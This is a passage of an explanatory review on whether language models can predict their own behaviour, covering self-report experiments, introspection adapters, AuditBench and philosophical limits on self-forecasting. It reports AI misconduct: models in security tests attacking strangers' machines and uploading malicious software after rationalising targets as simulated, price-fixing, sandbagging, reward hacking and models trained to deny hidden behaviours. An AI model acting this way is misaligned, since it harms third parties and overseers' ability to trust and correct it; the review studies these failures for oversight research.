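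To test whether models withhold accurate forecasts, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many of them it would engage in, then repeated the question with the sensitive behaviour left out. The difference between the answers gives a rate for the sensitive behaviour without requiring the model to admit to it openly. In preliminary tests, these rates did not correlate with behaviour. A slangy prompt that told the model "models do this all the time" did produce informative answers about forbidden tools (r = 0.47), but only from Llama 4 Maverick. Some suppression therefore does occur, but removing it rarely produces a good forecast.

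### People forecasting their own generosity

People make a similar error. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil. 83% said they would, and on average the students expected 56% of their peers to buy one. When the sale came, 43% did, so the students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 13 too high for their peers.

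Epley and Dunning concluded that people see others fairly realistically and that the error is mostly in how they see themselves. They attributed part of this error to how people use base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. Their participants used base rates to predict what others would do but largely ignored them when predicting their own behaviour.

The language models show the same gap between self and others, and in both cases asking what a typical member of the group would do can reduce the bias. The comparison is limited, though, because the students' estimates for their peers were close to the truth, while the models' estimates for AI agents were 31 points too high for reward hacking and 35 too low for forbidden tools. The causes may also differ. Students have a reputation and a self-image to protect, while models' self-forecasts may be too favourable because developers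 rewarded answers that describe a well-behaved assistant. Since the two studies concern different behaviours, they don't show whether the bias is larger in people or in models.

### Larger models

The three frontier models did not clearly give better self-reports than the smaller ones. On the four tests where the researchers could compare them fairly, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, but the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (r = 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily arise by chance. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the result may not apply to the best current models.

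Reasoning before answering improved two of the three models' forecasts from exact questions. It also improved their forecasts about AI agents in general, which suggests that the gain came from reading the questions more carefully rather than from better self-knowledge.

The scoring method also leaves out some correct answers. GPT-5.5 said that it would never use a forbidden tool, and in the frozen split it never did, in any condition. That left no pattern to predict, so the researchers had to exclude the model from the score for that test. Its denial was true, but models that did use forbidden tools said the same, so a developer could not have told GPT-5.5 apart from them by this answer.

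### Evidence for some self-knowledge

One result suggests that self-forecasts contain a little information that the average behaviour of other models does not. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what that average could predict, forecasts from exact questions still correlated with behaviour at 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Most of this came from discrimination (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21). Only the discrimination result was among the predictions they had written down in advance.

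The remaining signal is not necessarily self-knowledge. If odd wording in a loan application affects a model's decision, and its forecast takes that into account, the forecast may beat the average of the other models, even though any careful reader could have noticed the wording. Plain self-reports, which models made without seeing the exact questions, added no detectable signal.

In the long tasks, such as a dispute about an airline booking, the model saw only the opening state before forecasting an exchange that could run to 40 steps. It may have failed because long conversations are hard to predict, whoever is speaking. The result is also uncertain because there were only seven conditions, so a randomly shuffled forecast would score above 0.4 almost one time in five. The evidence against self-knowledge is therefore weaker for these long tasks, which developers most want to forecast, than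 for short exchanges, where the model saw everything that mattered.

The models may also have recognised the tests, since all nine evaluations are public. If a frontier model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, its measured rate is the wrong standard for judging its predictions about real use. Blandfort and Pawar could not detect whether this happened, and note that it could explain the frontier models' spotless records on some tests.

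The higher correlations that Kocielnik and colleagues found with specific questions about intentions don't contradict these results, because a model could do well on their test without knowing which situations bring out its worst behaviour.

Self-reports were also modestly accurate in other studies of practical tasks. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' self-descriptions with what they did in everyday agent tasks, on 23 points such as how the assistant responds when it can't satisfy every constraint. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times with the options shuffled. The models picked their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because a model could score well by describing a typical assistant if most assistants respond to conflicting constraints in the same way.

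Models also forecast their own success poorly. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* found that models predicting whether they would solve Python coding tasks were overconfident and poor at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were no better at making this distinction. Even so, in the scenarios the researchers modelled, the forecasts were good enough to make some difference to how well a model could acquire resources or escape its developer's control.

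### "I would stop if it were real"

Security tests at Anthropic accidentally produced both forecasts and real misconduct. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during these tests. The models were told to find a secret on a practice target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In one incident, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica, and attacked neighbouring machines that belonged to strangers. Investigators later replayed the record, paused it at various points, and asked the model whether it would still take the next step if it knew for certain that the system it was about to act on was real. The answer was no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, the model still carried on with the task,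 usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

Other replays, however, suggest that the forecast was roughly true. When the investigators inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never tried to attack real targets, although it then went looking for simulated ones.

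The forecast failed because the model hardly ever concluded that the forecast's condition was met. While working, it read 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy that saw the same items one at a time read 66% of them that way. In replays of the point where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. To predict its own behaviour, it would have had to predict how it would interpret evidence while it still had a task to finish.

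Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public code library in another of the incidents, said that it would not take a certain step if the target were real, and put the chance that it was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2% to fit its plan, instead of changing the plan.

A model's stated principles can also fail to predict its behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

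These cases come from a handful of unusual runs, and all 300 answers concern one incident, so they can't show how often forecasts fail in general. Other models graded most of the answers, and the wording of a question changed the models' answers. The cases add to Blandfort and Pawar's averages by showing one way an honest forecast can mislead. The forecast "I would not attack a real company" describes what the model would do once it was certain the company was real, but a developer needs to know what it would do when the evidence is mixed and stopping means failing the task.

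### Forecasting without asking

Developers can also predict a model's behaviour by testing it in situations like those it will face. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from a description of each test, then observed what the models did in them. This was the most expensive method they tried, and its results had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour on the actual tests. The exception was the test involving blackmail and lethal inaction, where the correlation was 0.56.

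Surprisingly, that figure fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer could read the original material. Its scenarios resembled the originals, with an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. Scenarios written from the description alone presented the decision immediately.

Testing a new model on real conversations avoids the need to invent realistic ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared these rates with those after release. Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

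That number is not comparable with the 0.24 for self-forecasts from exact questions, because it covers kinds of misbehaviour that range from very rare to fairly common, and a forecaster can score well just by knowing which kinds are rare. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases.

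The method's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of reward hacking that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. Long tasks with tools are therefore difficult for this method too, though the researchers had some success when they used a model to simulate the tools' responses.

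An outsider can also forecast from test results alone. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes running one set of tests on a model, having someone such as the developer's evaluation team predict the results of a second set, and then checking the predictions. Their accuracy would indicate how far to trust conclusions about untested situations. A model's forecast of its own results could be scored the same way and compared with the outsider's, provided that someone also asked the model about AI agents in general.

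When nobody can test a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model, or asking the model the generic question while showing it the exact situation. The second option is less biased than asking "would you?", but it is still a weak guide, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the differences between conditions. They also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, which improved some forecasts but changed the behaviour the models were trying to forecast.

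## Training models to report their own tendencies

If a model doesn't know how it tends to behave, its developers could measure its behaviour and fine-tune it to report the results. But fine-tuning changes weights that also produce the behaviour, so the training can change the behaviour and leave the reports out of date.

Training a model to report a tendency could change the tendency and make the report wrong. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and a developer trains it to say so. If the training also raises the rate to 40%, the model's report is now too low. The developer could go back to the original model and train it to say 40%, but that might produce a rate of 44%, and training it to say 44% might produce 45.6%. In this example the changes shrink each round, and the stated and actual rates converge at about 46.7%. If the changes didn't shrink, the two rates might never match.

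Li counts this among the main obstacles to training models that explain themselves. Developers can remeasure the behaviour continually during training, remeasure it at intervals, or keep the original measurements and hope the behaviour doesn't change much.

### Describing a former self

Blandfort and Pawar tested how much this matters, using yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. They measured how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This gap varies widely between models, so knowing how a typical assistant answers does little to help predict a particular model's gap. They then showed each of four models groups of sample questions, asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes", and trained it to give the rate they had measured for that model.

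The table shows how well the models predicted their own gaps in 40 categories left out of training, and how much the training changed those gaps.

| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | Change in behaviour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 4 |

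All four models improved, but Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, still partly describes itself as it was before the training. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.93 between its predictions and its new behaviour. Both could be true if Llama now ranks the categories correctly but still predicts its old levels for them. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether more rounds would make the predictions match the behaviour.

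The gains were also narrow. On the discrimination test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this rise leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect what Gemma learned about itself. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14. None of these gains carried over consistently to sycophancy or exam accuracy.

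Training on single answers, as Binder and colleagues did, didn't help with rates either. It raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. So a model that predicts its next answer well may still misreport its general tendencies.

### Keeping the model still

One remedy is to add a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour during training. Karvonen and colleagues did this while training Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its behaviour. The penalty grew as the model's next-word probabilities in ordinary conversation moved away from their original values. It kept the behaviour almost unchanged, but the predictions were no more accurate than without it, so changes in behaviour during training were probably not what limited accuracy. The penalty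 is still useful because a developer could add this training to a finished assistant without altering how it treats users.

Another remedy is to train a model to describe a frozen copy of itself. Li and colleagues, at MIT and the research organisation Transluce, left one copy of a model untouched and trained a second copy to explain it, so the second copy was describing the model as it was before this training. In one task, they ran the first copy on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The second copy had to say whether the answer would change, and to what. The trained Qwen3-8B got this exactly right 64.0% of the time when explaining the untouched Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training, scored 54.1% when explaining Qwen, and Qwen without the training scored 5.0%.

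### How an introspection adapter works

An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. A developer can attach it, ask questions, and remove it again, which leaves the fine-tuned model exactly as it was. Earlier adapters of this kind, by Goel and colleagues, could not describe unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome this with larger models and more varied training. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, in four steps:

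1. They chose a behaviour, such as adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They instructed the original model, M, to behave that way and kept the replies in which it did.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of M on those replies, usually leaving out the instruction. This gave a set of added weights, Δᵢ, that produces the behaviour.
3. They wrote a description in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
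4. After doing this for hundreds of behaviours, they trained a single adapter, A, to make every copy give its own description when asked a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.

The fourth step minimises the loss

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)].

Here x is the question, y is the correct description of copy i, and p is the probability that the copy assigns to y with the adapter attached. E is the average over copies and questions. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole description into a sum over its tokens. A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 90% adds 0.11. Training changes only A, while M and every Δᵢ stay frozen. The copies receive the same kinds of general question, but the correct answers differ between copies, so A can succeed only by using what each Δᵢ does to the computation.

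An adapter trained this way also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. To discourage this, Shenoy and colleagues held back a tenth of the behaviours for a second stage of training. They used the adapter to generate several descriptions of the model copies with those behaviours, and another model scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then paired a description that scored at least 7 with one at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to make the better description more likely relative to the worse one. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage, which used direct preference optimisation, clearly improved accuracy.

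The descriptions used in training leave out how often a copy shows its behaviour. The rates varied greatly, and some copies trained on rare habits never showed them in testing, but the adapter still learned to report those habits. Its reports therefore describe what the fine-tuning was meant to teach more than they describe the model's disposition.

### Finding hidden behaviours

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, including excessive deference to users and covert political loyalties. The models had also been trained to deny these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated each model using one tool at a time. It succeeded in 59% of investigations with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best method, and 44% with the best rival method that reads a model's internals.

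The agent could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right, so the 59% is not the accuracy of a single report. Shenoy and colleagues found at least one correct description among the adapter's own answers for 50 of the 56 models. A developer who didn't already know the hidden behaviour would still have to tell the correct answers from the false ones.

A harder case was a model trained to exploit an automatic grader's errors. It had learned 52 habits, all aimed at getting high scores from that grader. Asked 100 questions, it reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a habit it had not been directly trained to have. But it never stated its central aim, which would have been more useful for forecasting than the list of habits because it could also be used to predict habits not on the list.

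Shenoy and colleagues also examined nine models that complied with harmful requests written in code but otherwise behaved normally. Another model summarised the adapter's answers as five guesses. In 57.8% of attempts, at least one guess correctly described the missing refusals, though the adapter never mentioned the code. This scoring is generous. One attempt counted as a success although it included both a guess that the model follows requests uncritically and a guess that it refuses requests it considers harmful, though inconsistently.

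Larger models were better at describing new behaviours of familiar kinds. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion, while models without an adapter stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped with familiar kinds, raising the 14-billion-weight model's score from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, however, the same model reached only 10.0% with five categories and didn't improve with more.

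### False alarms

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The UK AI Security Institute had made two sandbagging models for an exercise in which ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, these models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

One such answer is therefore weak evidence. If one model in ten sandbags, a single report of sandbagging raises the probability for that model from 10% to about 19%. Asking many questions and comparing how often each model reports sandbagging would help only if harmless models had similar false-alarm rates, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models to compare. The details in the reports were also usually wrong. The reports tended to describe answering certain questions incorrectly unless the user gave a password,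 which was how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set worked.

An adapter works even less well for behaviours that the model had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviours that the models never reported without an adapter. When they added the behaviours to a model after training the adapter, the model reported them with the adapter 22% and 26% of the time. When the behaviours were already in the base model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Many of the other behaviours that a base model reports with the adapter come from the adapter's training set, and the model doesn't have them.

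This weakness matters because the tendencies developers most want to forecast, such as giving in to pushback, usually come from the assistant's ordinary training. They may also be harder to detect inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped researchers find implanted behaviours, did not improve predictions about behaviours that had arisen naturally. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a model represent concepts that are absent from the prompt, so those concepts stand out. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is often an ordinary feature of the prompt.

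### Unintended effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. For instance, training a customer-service model on harmless conversations may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Such changes are unplanned, so no one can write a correct description of them in advance.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, obtained descriptions by measuring how fine-tuning had changed models. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The training tasks often had nothing to do with safety. The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations, and another model rated how far each reply complied, from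 1 to 5. For example, if a model's average for fraud rose from 1.5 to 1.8 after fine-tuning, the correct report was that it had become slightly riskier.

The researchers trained a standard introspection adapter and a new design on these reports. The new design receives the original model's computation and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. They compared both with a probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a new model had become safer, riskier or neither.

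| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer from training | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
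| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The new adapter had the highest accuracy in every column, and asking the model without an adapter did worse than random guessing. But for Gemma in new categories, the new adapter barely beat a fixed answer that ignores the model. The fixed answer's accuracy is inflated because one kind of change was much more common than the others. On a score that weights the three possible answers equally, the adapters and the probe all beat the fixed answer in every column, though for Gemma in new categories the probe scored 33.1 and the new adapter 26.3.

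Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write an account of what changed. Yoshida and colleagues asked for free-form reports and had a language model compare them with reference reports based on the models' actual replies. Both adapters did much better than the fine-tuned models without an adapter, and the new design did best throughout. For now, the most practical use of the method is probably as a first check on a fine-tuned model, since it takes little compute and can help a developer decide where to run proper safety tests.

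### Self-knowledge or a decoder?

A sceptic would say that this training teaches the model nothing about itself. Researchers measure or choose a behaviour, write a description of it, and train an adapter (a set of extra weights) to match the traces of fine-tuning with descriptions. On this view, the adapter is a decoder, and it is incidental that it runs inside the model it decodes.

Several results support the sceptic. The probe classified changes about as well as the adapters did, though a probe has no self-knowledge. The adapters also defaulted to stock descriptions from their training, as with the passwords. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites evidence that a system can pass standard tests of describing a model's internal states without access to that model's internals. Passing such tests therefore doesn't show that the system has read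 the model's states, let alone that the model has read its own.

Singh and colleagues argue that when a model explains its own computations better than another model does, the advantage follows simply from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When Llama-3.1-70B described what directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, it scored 63.9 out of 100. After the researchers trained a translation between the two models' activations, it scored 74.1, close to the 76.2 that the smaller model scored when describing its own.

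The best argument on the other side is that an adapter needs to add very little. Shenoy and colleagues reduced the adapter for Qwen3-14B to rank 1 in a single layer, and it kept 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even one vector, the same for every model and question, made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A single vector can't store descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the information must already be in the fine-tuned models, in a form close to words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out a latent ability instead of teaching a new one.

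They also looked for that information directly in a model trained to attach a safety warning to every sentence. Using the logit lens, they found words about hazards and protective gear even without the adapter, though these words faded before the last layers unless the adapter was applied. This is a single example, and it doesn't show that the model represents the habit as its own. A model that puts safety warnings in everything it writes will have such words in its activations because it is about to use them.

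The model seems to supply the information and the language, and the adapter connects them. The reports depend on the fine-tuning, since the same adapter and question produce different answers in different fine-tuned copies. Yoshida and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier. When they moved activations from one model into the other, the second model's answer shifted towards the first's. But this doesn't show that the report and the behaviour have the same cause. Fine-tuning might make one change that drives the behaviour and another that the adapter uses to produce the report, a problem Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing.

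Two experiments would help settle the question. Researchers could weaken the part of a fine-tuned copy's added weights that drives its behaviour and see whether the adapter's report changes too. They could also train a separate copy of the original model, using the same examples, to describe the fine-tuned copies from their activations. If this separate copy did as well as the adapter, a model would have no advantage in describing itself. Shenoy and colleagues leave such tests to future work and don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

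### Does the difference matter for prediction?

For someone who only wants to predict what a model will do, an accurate decoder is as useful as accurate self-knowledge. It may even be better, because it depends less on what the model has learned to report. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviours, yet the adapter still got correct descriptions from most of them.

Whether training produces a decoder or only prompts the model to express what it already knows matters more when a developer has to decide which reports to trust. A decoder will probably do worst on behaviours unlike those in its training, and may describe them as the most similar behaviour it was trained on. If the model already had the knowledge and only needed prompting, it should report unfamiliar behaviours about as well as familiar ones. Qwen3-14B was correct on 64.4% of familiar kinds of behaviour but only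 10.0% on AuditBench, though some of the gap may be because the AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviours. A developer should therefore treat a report of an unfamiliar behaviour mainly as a reason to run a test.

The assistant also can't use this information itself once the developer removes the adapter. It can't warn a user that it tends to give in under pressure, or hand over a task that it is likely to get wrong.

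In either case, a report such as "I introduce errors when asked to fix spelling" leaves out most of what a forecast needs, including how often this happens and whether it would also happen in a legal contract. A fair test would have an outsider forecast how often a model shows a behaviour in various situations, with and without the adapter's report, and compare the accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check after training models to explain their own behaviour in free text. The explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the claims in them were confident and specific but often wrong.

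## Arguments that self-knowledge has limits

Better training may fix some of the failures in these experiments, but philosophers and AI researchers have offered several arguments that others may have causes no training can remove. These arguments differ greatly in how much they rule out. One holds only until developers change what they reward, and another is logically conclusive but applies to very few real cases.

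### What training rewards

Accurate self-knowledge was never the aim when developers trained today's models to write, which suggests this argument:

1. Training gives a model the abilities that improve its score on the training task.
2. Pre-training scores a model on predicting text that others wrote. Post-training scores it on answers that raters or automatic graders prefer.
3. Neither score depends on whether the model's statements about itself match its behaviour.
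4. We therefore have no reason to expect accurate self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar use a version of this argument to explain why models describe themselves in generic terms. The argument is strong for pre-training, where "I" almost always refers to the person who wrote the text. If a forum post begins "When people criticise me, I usually", knowing how the network itself responds to criticism does little to help predict the next word.

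Post-training can even reward models for describing themselves inaccurately. Suppose a model abandons its correct answers 30% of the time when users object. If asked about this, it could give the true figure or say that it stands by correct answers. A rater who can't check may well prefer the second reply because it is more reassuring.

The best reply is that a model sometimes has to anticipate its own output to produce it well. When writing a rhyming couplet, for example, it helps to choose the last word of the second line before starting that line. Training on problems with checkable answers adds another incentive, because the model then builds on its own text. Suppose a correct product earns 1 point and using a calculator, which is always right, loses 0.1. A model that gets 98% of two-digit products right but only 30% of seven-digit ones scores best by using the calculator only for the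 long ones, averaging 0.98 on short products and 0.9 on long ones. Training would push the model to use the calculator based on its own accuracy, rather than the accuracy of the people whose text it learned from.

This isn't enough to show that the model can report on its own abilities, though. It could learn when to use the calculator without being able to say how often it would get answers wrong on its own, much as a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how.

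Even so, the conclusion in step 4 is too strong, because abilities can develop without a direct reward. The largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues studied learned to report its implanted preferences accurately, although its training examples contained only choices. The argument is a good reason to distrust unchecked self-reports, especially where one answer sounds better than another. It no longer holds once developers reward accurate reports, which they can do for any behaviour they can measure.

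### Rates and single forward passes

Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that a rate appears in no single forward pass leads to a more specific argument:

1. To read off a fact about itself, a model needs that fact in its activations when it answers.
2. A feature of its reply to one prompt can be in the activations once it has read the prompt, because it is already working out the reply.
3. A rate describes how the weights respond to many different prompts, and no single forward pass works through them all.
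4. The model therefore has no rate to read off. Training can at most teach it to associate a kind of situation with a number.

Their training experiments fit this account. As with Llama, training Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B to predict their next answers made them better at that task but hardly changed how well their self-reported rates matched their behaviour. Training on rates did not consistently improve forecasts that models made from the exact questions. But the same results would appear if fine-tuning improved little beyond the trained task.

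The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. No single forward pass works through every situation, but one can contain a quantity that affects behaviour in all of them. Bozoukov and colleagues made a model take risks by adding a constant vector to its activations, and that vector was also present when the model described itself. Likewise, a character's preference for high ceilings must be available whenever a choice involves ceilings, and some models learned to report such preferences.

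Those models reported a leaning or a preference weight, but a rate also depends on how often different situations arise. Suppose a model gives in to 20% of polite objections and 80% of angry ones. If one user in ten is angry, its overall rate is 26%. If half are angry, it is 50%. The model is the same in both cases, so it can't find its overall rate by inspecting itself, however well it does so. It could still report correctly that anger makes it more likely to give in. The argument therefore weakens claims about rates much more than it weakens claims about values.

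A model could also estimate a rate over many forward passes, for example by writing replies to twenty imagined objections and counting how often it gives in. If the true rate is 30%, a count from twenty cases will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The model can also read its earlier replies, so the later ones may copy them. Putting each objection in a separate conversation would prevent the copying, but the developer would then be running a small behavioural test instead of asking for a self-report.

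Blandfort and Pawar propose ways to check their account. One is to show a model all the questions in a subject, ask for an overall rate, and compare this with the average of its forecasts for each question. The model has the same information in both cases, so if its difficulty is in combining information across questions, the average should be more accurate. A more direct check would use a linear probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers. If the probe succeeded where the model's own report failed, the activations would contain information that the model was failing to report. The probe would have to beat one given only the topic, since some topics produce more errors in every model.

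### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose an agent that handles refunds has an odd instruction: write down whether you will approve the next request, then do the opposite. If it writes "approve", it rejects the request, and if it writes "reject", it approves. Let 1 stand for approval and 0 for rejection. The agent's action a then depends on its prediction p:

a = 1 − p

An accurate prediction requires p = a, but the rule sets a = 1 − p, so p would have to equal 1 − p, which is false for both 0 and 1. More knowledge or computing power would not help. The problem doesn't depend on free will or chance either, because a few lines of ordinary code could follow the same rule. Ismael points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is not difficult to show that such a device is physically possible. If forced to reveal its forecast,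 even the intelligence Laplace imagined, which could calculate the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle, would have trouble predicting the device.

The argument has two premises. The forecast must reach the agent before it acts, and the agent must respond to every possible forecast by making it false. Few agents meet the second condition. Suppose the agent forecasts a probability q that it will approve, and that seeing this forecast changes the actual probability to f(q). The forecast is accurate if

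f(q) = q.

Suppose an agent forecasts that it will approve with probability q, and its actual probability of approving is then f(q). If f has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast is accurate. The difference f(q) − q is at least 0 when q is 0 and at most 0 when q is 1, so it must equal 0 for some q from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that approves with probability 1 − q can correctly forecast 0.5. Only a rule with a jump can make every forecast wrong, such as approving whenever q is below 0.5 and rejecting otherwise.

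MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, made a similar point about people. He imagined a scientist who can calculate what a man's brain is about to do and writes down the result. If the scientist describes the man's breathing, reading the description may excite the man and change his breathing rate, but the scientist can allow for this and write down a rate that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay argued that the scientist can't do the same when describing the part of the brain that will take in the description, because believing the description would make it out of date. The description could be correct as long as the man didn't see it, but he would be wrong to believe it.

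Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could predict all of its own future states. Predicting is one of the things the machine does, so a complete prediction would have to include the act of making it. His argument concerns complete prediction, but a developer who asks whether an agent will approve a refund needs only that one fact.

Even the contrary refund agent is predictable if it doesn't see the forecast. The developer can describe the agent's instruction to another copy of the model in a separate conversation and ask what the agent will do. If the agent always writes "approve" and then rejects, the copy can correctly predict that, because the agent can't defy a forecast it never reads. Most forecasting experiments also put the question and the behaviour in separate conversations, so self-defeating forecasts can't explain the poor results.

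The forecast can affect the agent even when their conversations are separate. The agent might find the forecast in a log, or the developer might use it as training data and so change the agent's behaviour. Because both copies run on the same weights, the agent could also work out what the other copy probably predicted and do the opposite. It would have to know what the developer had asked, and at a sampling temperature above zero it couldn't be sure of the answer. This is mainly a concern with a model that acts against the people monitoring it.

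An ordinary assistant's forecast is more likely to be self-fulfilling, just as the assistant's questionnaire answers can shape what it does later in the same conversation. If the refund agent followed whatever it had written, either "approve" or "reject" would be accurate, but the forecast wouldn't show what the agent would have done if nobody had asked.

### The cost of simulating a long task

If each step of a task depends on the results of earlier steps, and no shortcut leads to the outcome, the only sure way to find out how the task ends is to work through it. To forecast its conduct over forty steps of 500 tokens each, a model would have to generate about 20,000 tokens, plus everything the customer and the software would send back. By then it would have more or less done the task. A model that answers "3%" straight away generates only a few tokens.

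A simulation that uses less compute but is slightly wrong at each step soon diverges from what the model would actually do. If a model predicts each step of a forty-step sequence correctly 95% of the time, given that it got the earlier ones right, it will predict the whole sequence correctly only about 13% of the time.

Most useful forecasts don't need that much detail. A weak chess player can safely predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without predicting any of the moves. Suppose an airline's agent breaks company policy in response to 2% of polite messages and 10% of insistent ones. If each message carries the same risk regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one breach in ten messages is

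1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

for a polite customer, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% for an insistent one. This forecast takes two rates and the length of the conversation, with no simulated dialogue. Real messages aren't independent, since an agent that has refused five times may be firmer or weaker at the sixth request. But a developer could measure that as well and include it in the summary.

Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that long tasks are hard to predict by any method. The table shows their average scores separately for the five tests in which the model saw everything relevant and the four agent tests in which it saw only the opening state.

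| Source of the forecast | Five single-exchange tests | Four agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from exact questions | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from exact questions | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The forecasts in the last row involve no simulation, but they were also much worse on the agent tests, so the effort of simulating oneself can't be the whole explanation. Agents may differ more from one another on long tasks, and these tests had so few conditions that the scores are unreliable.

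According to the argument, neither the model nor an outsider can forecast a long task exactly without a lot of computation. Rough forecasts are still possible from a good summary, which the model would have to get from training or from a record of its earlier runs. A developer who needs more detail can simulate the task, usually better by running the agent in a test environment than by having it imagine the task.

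### Questions that leave out what matters

The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what would have been true if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Perhaps both would have been French, or perhaps both Italian. Nothing in the question settles it, and more research on the two men wouldn't help. Questions about what a model would do can have the same defect:

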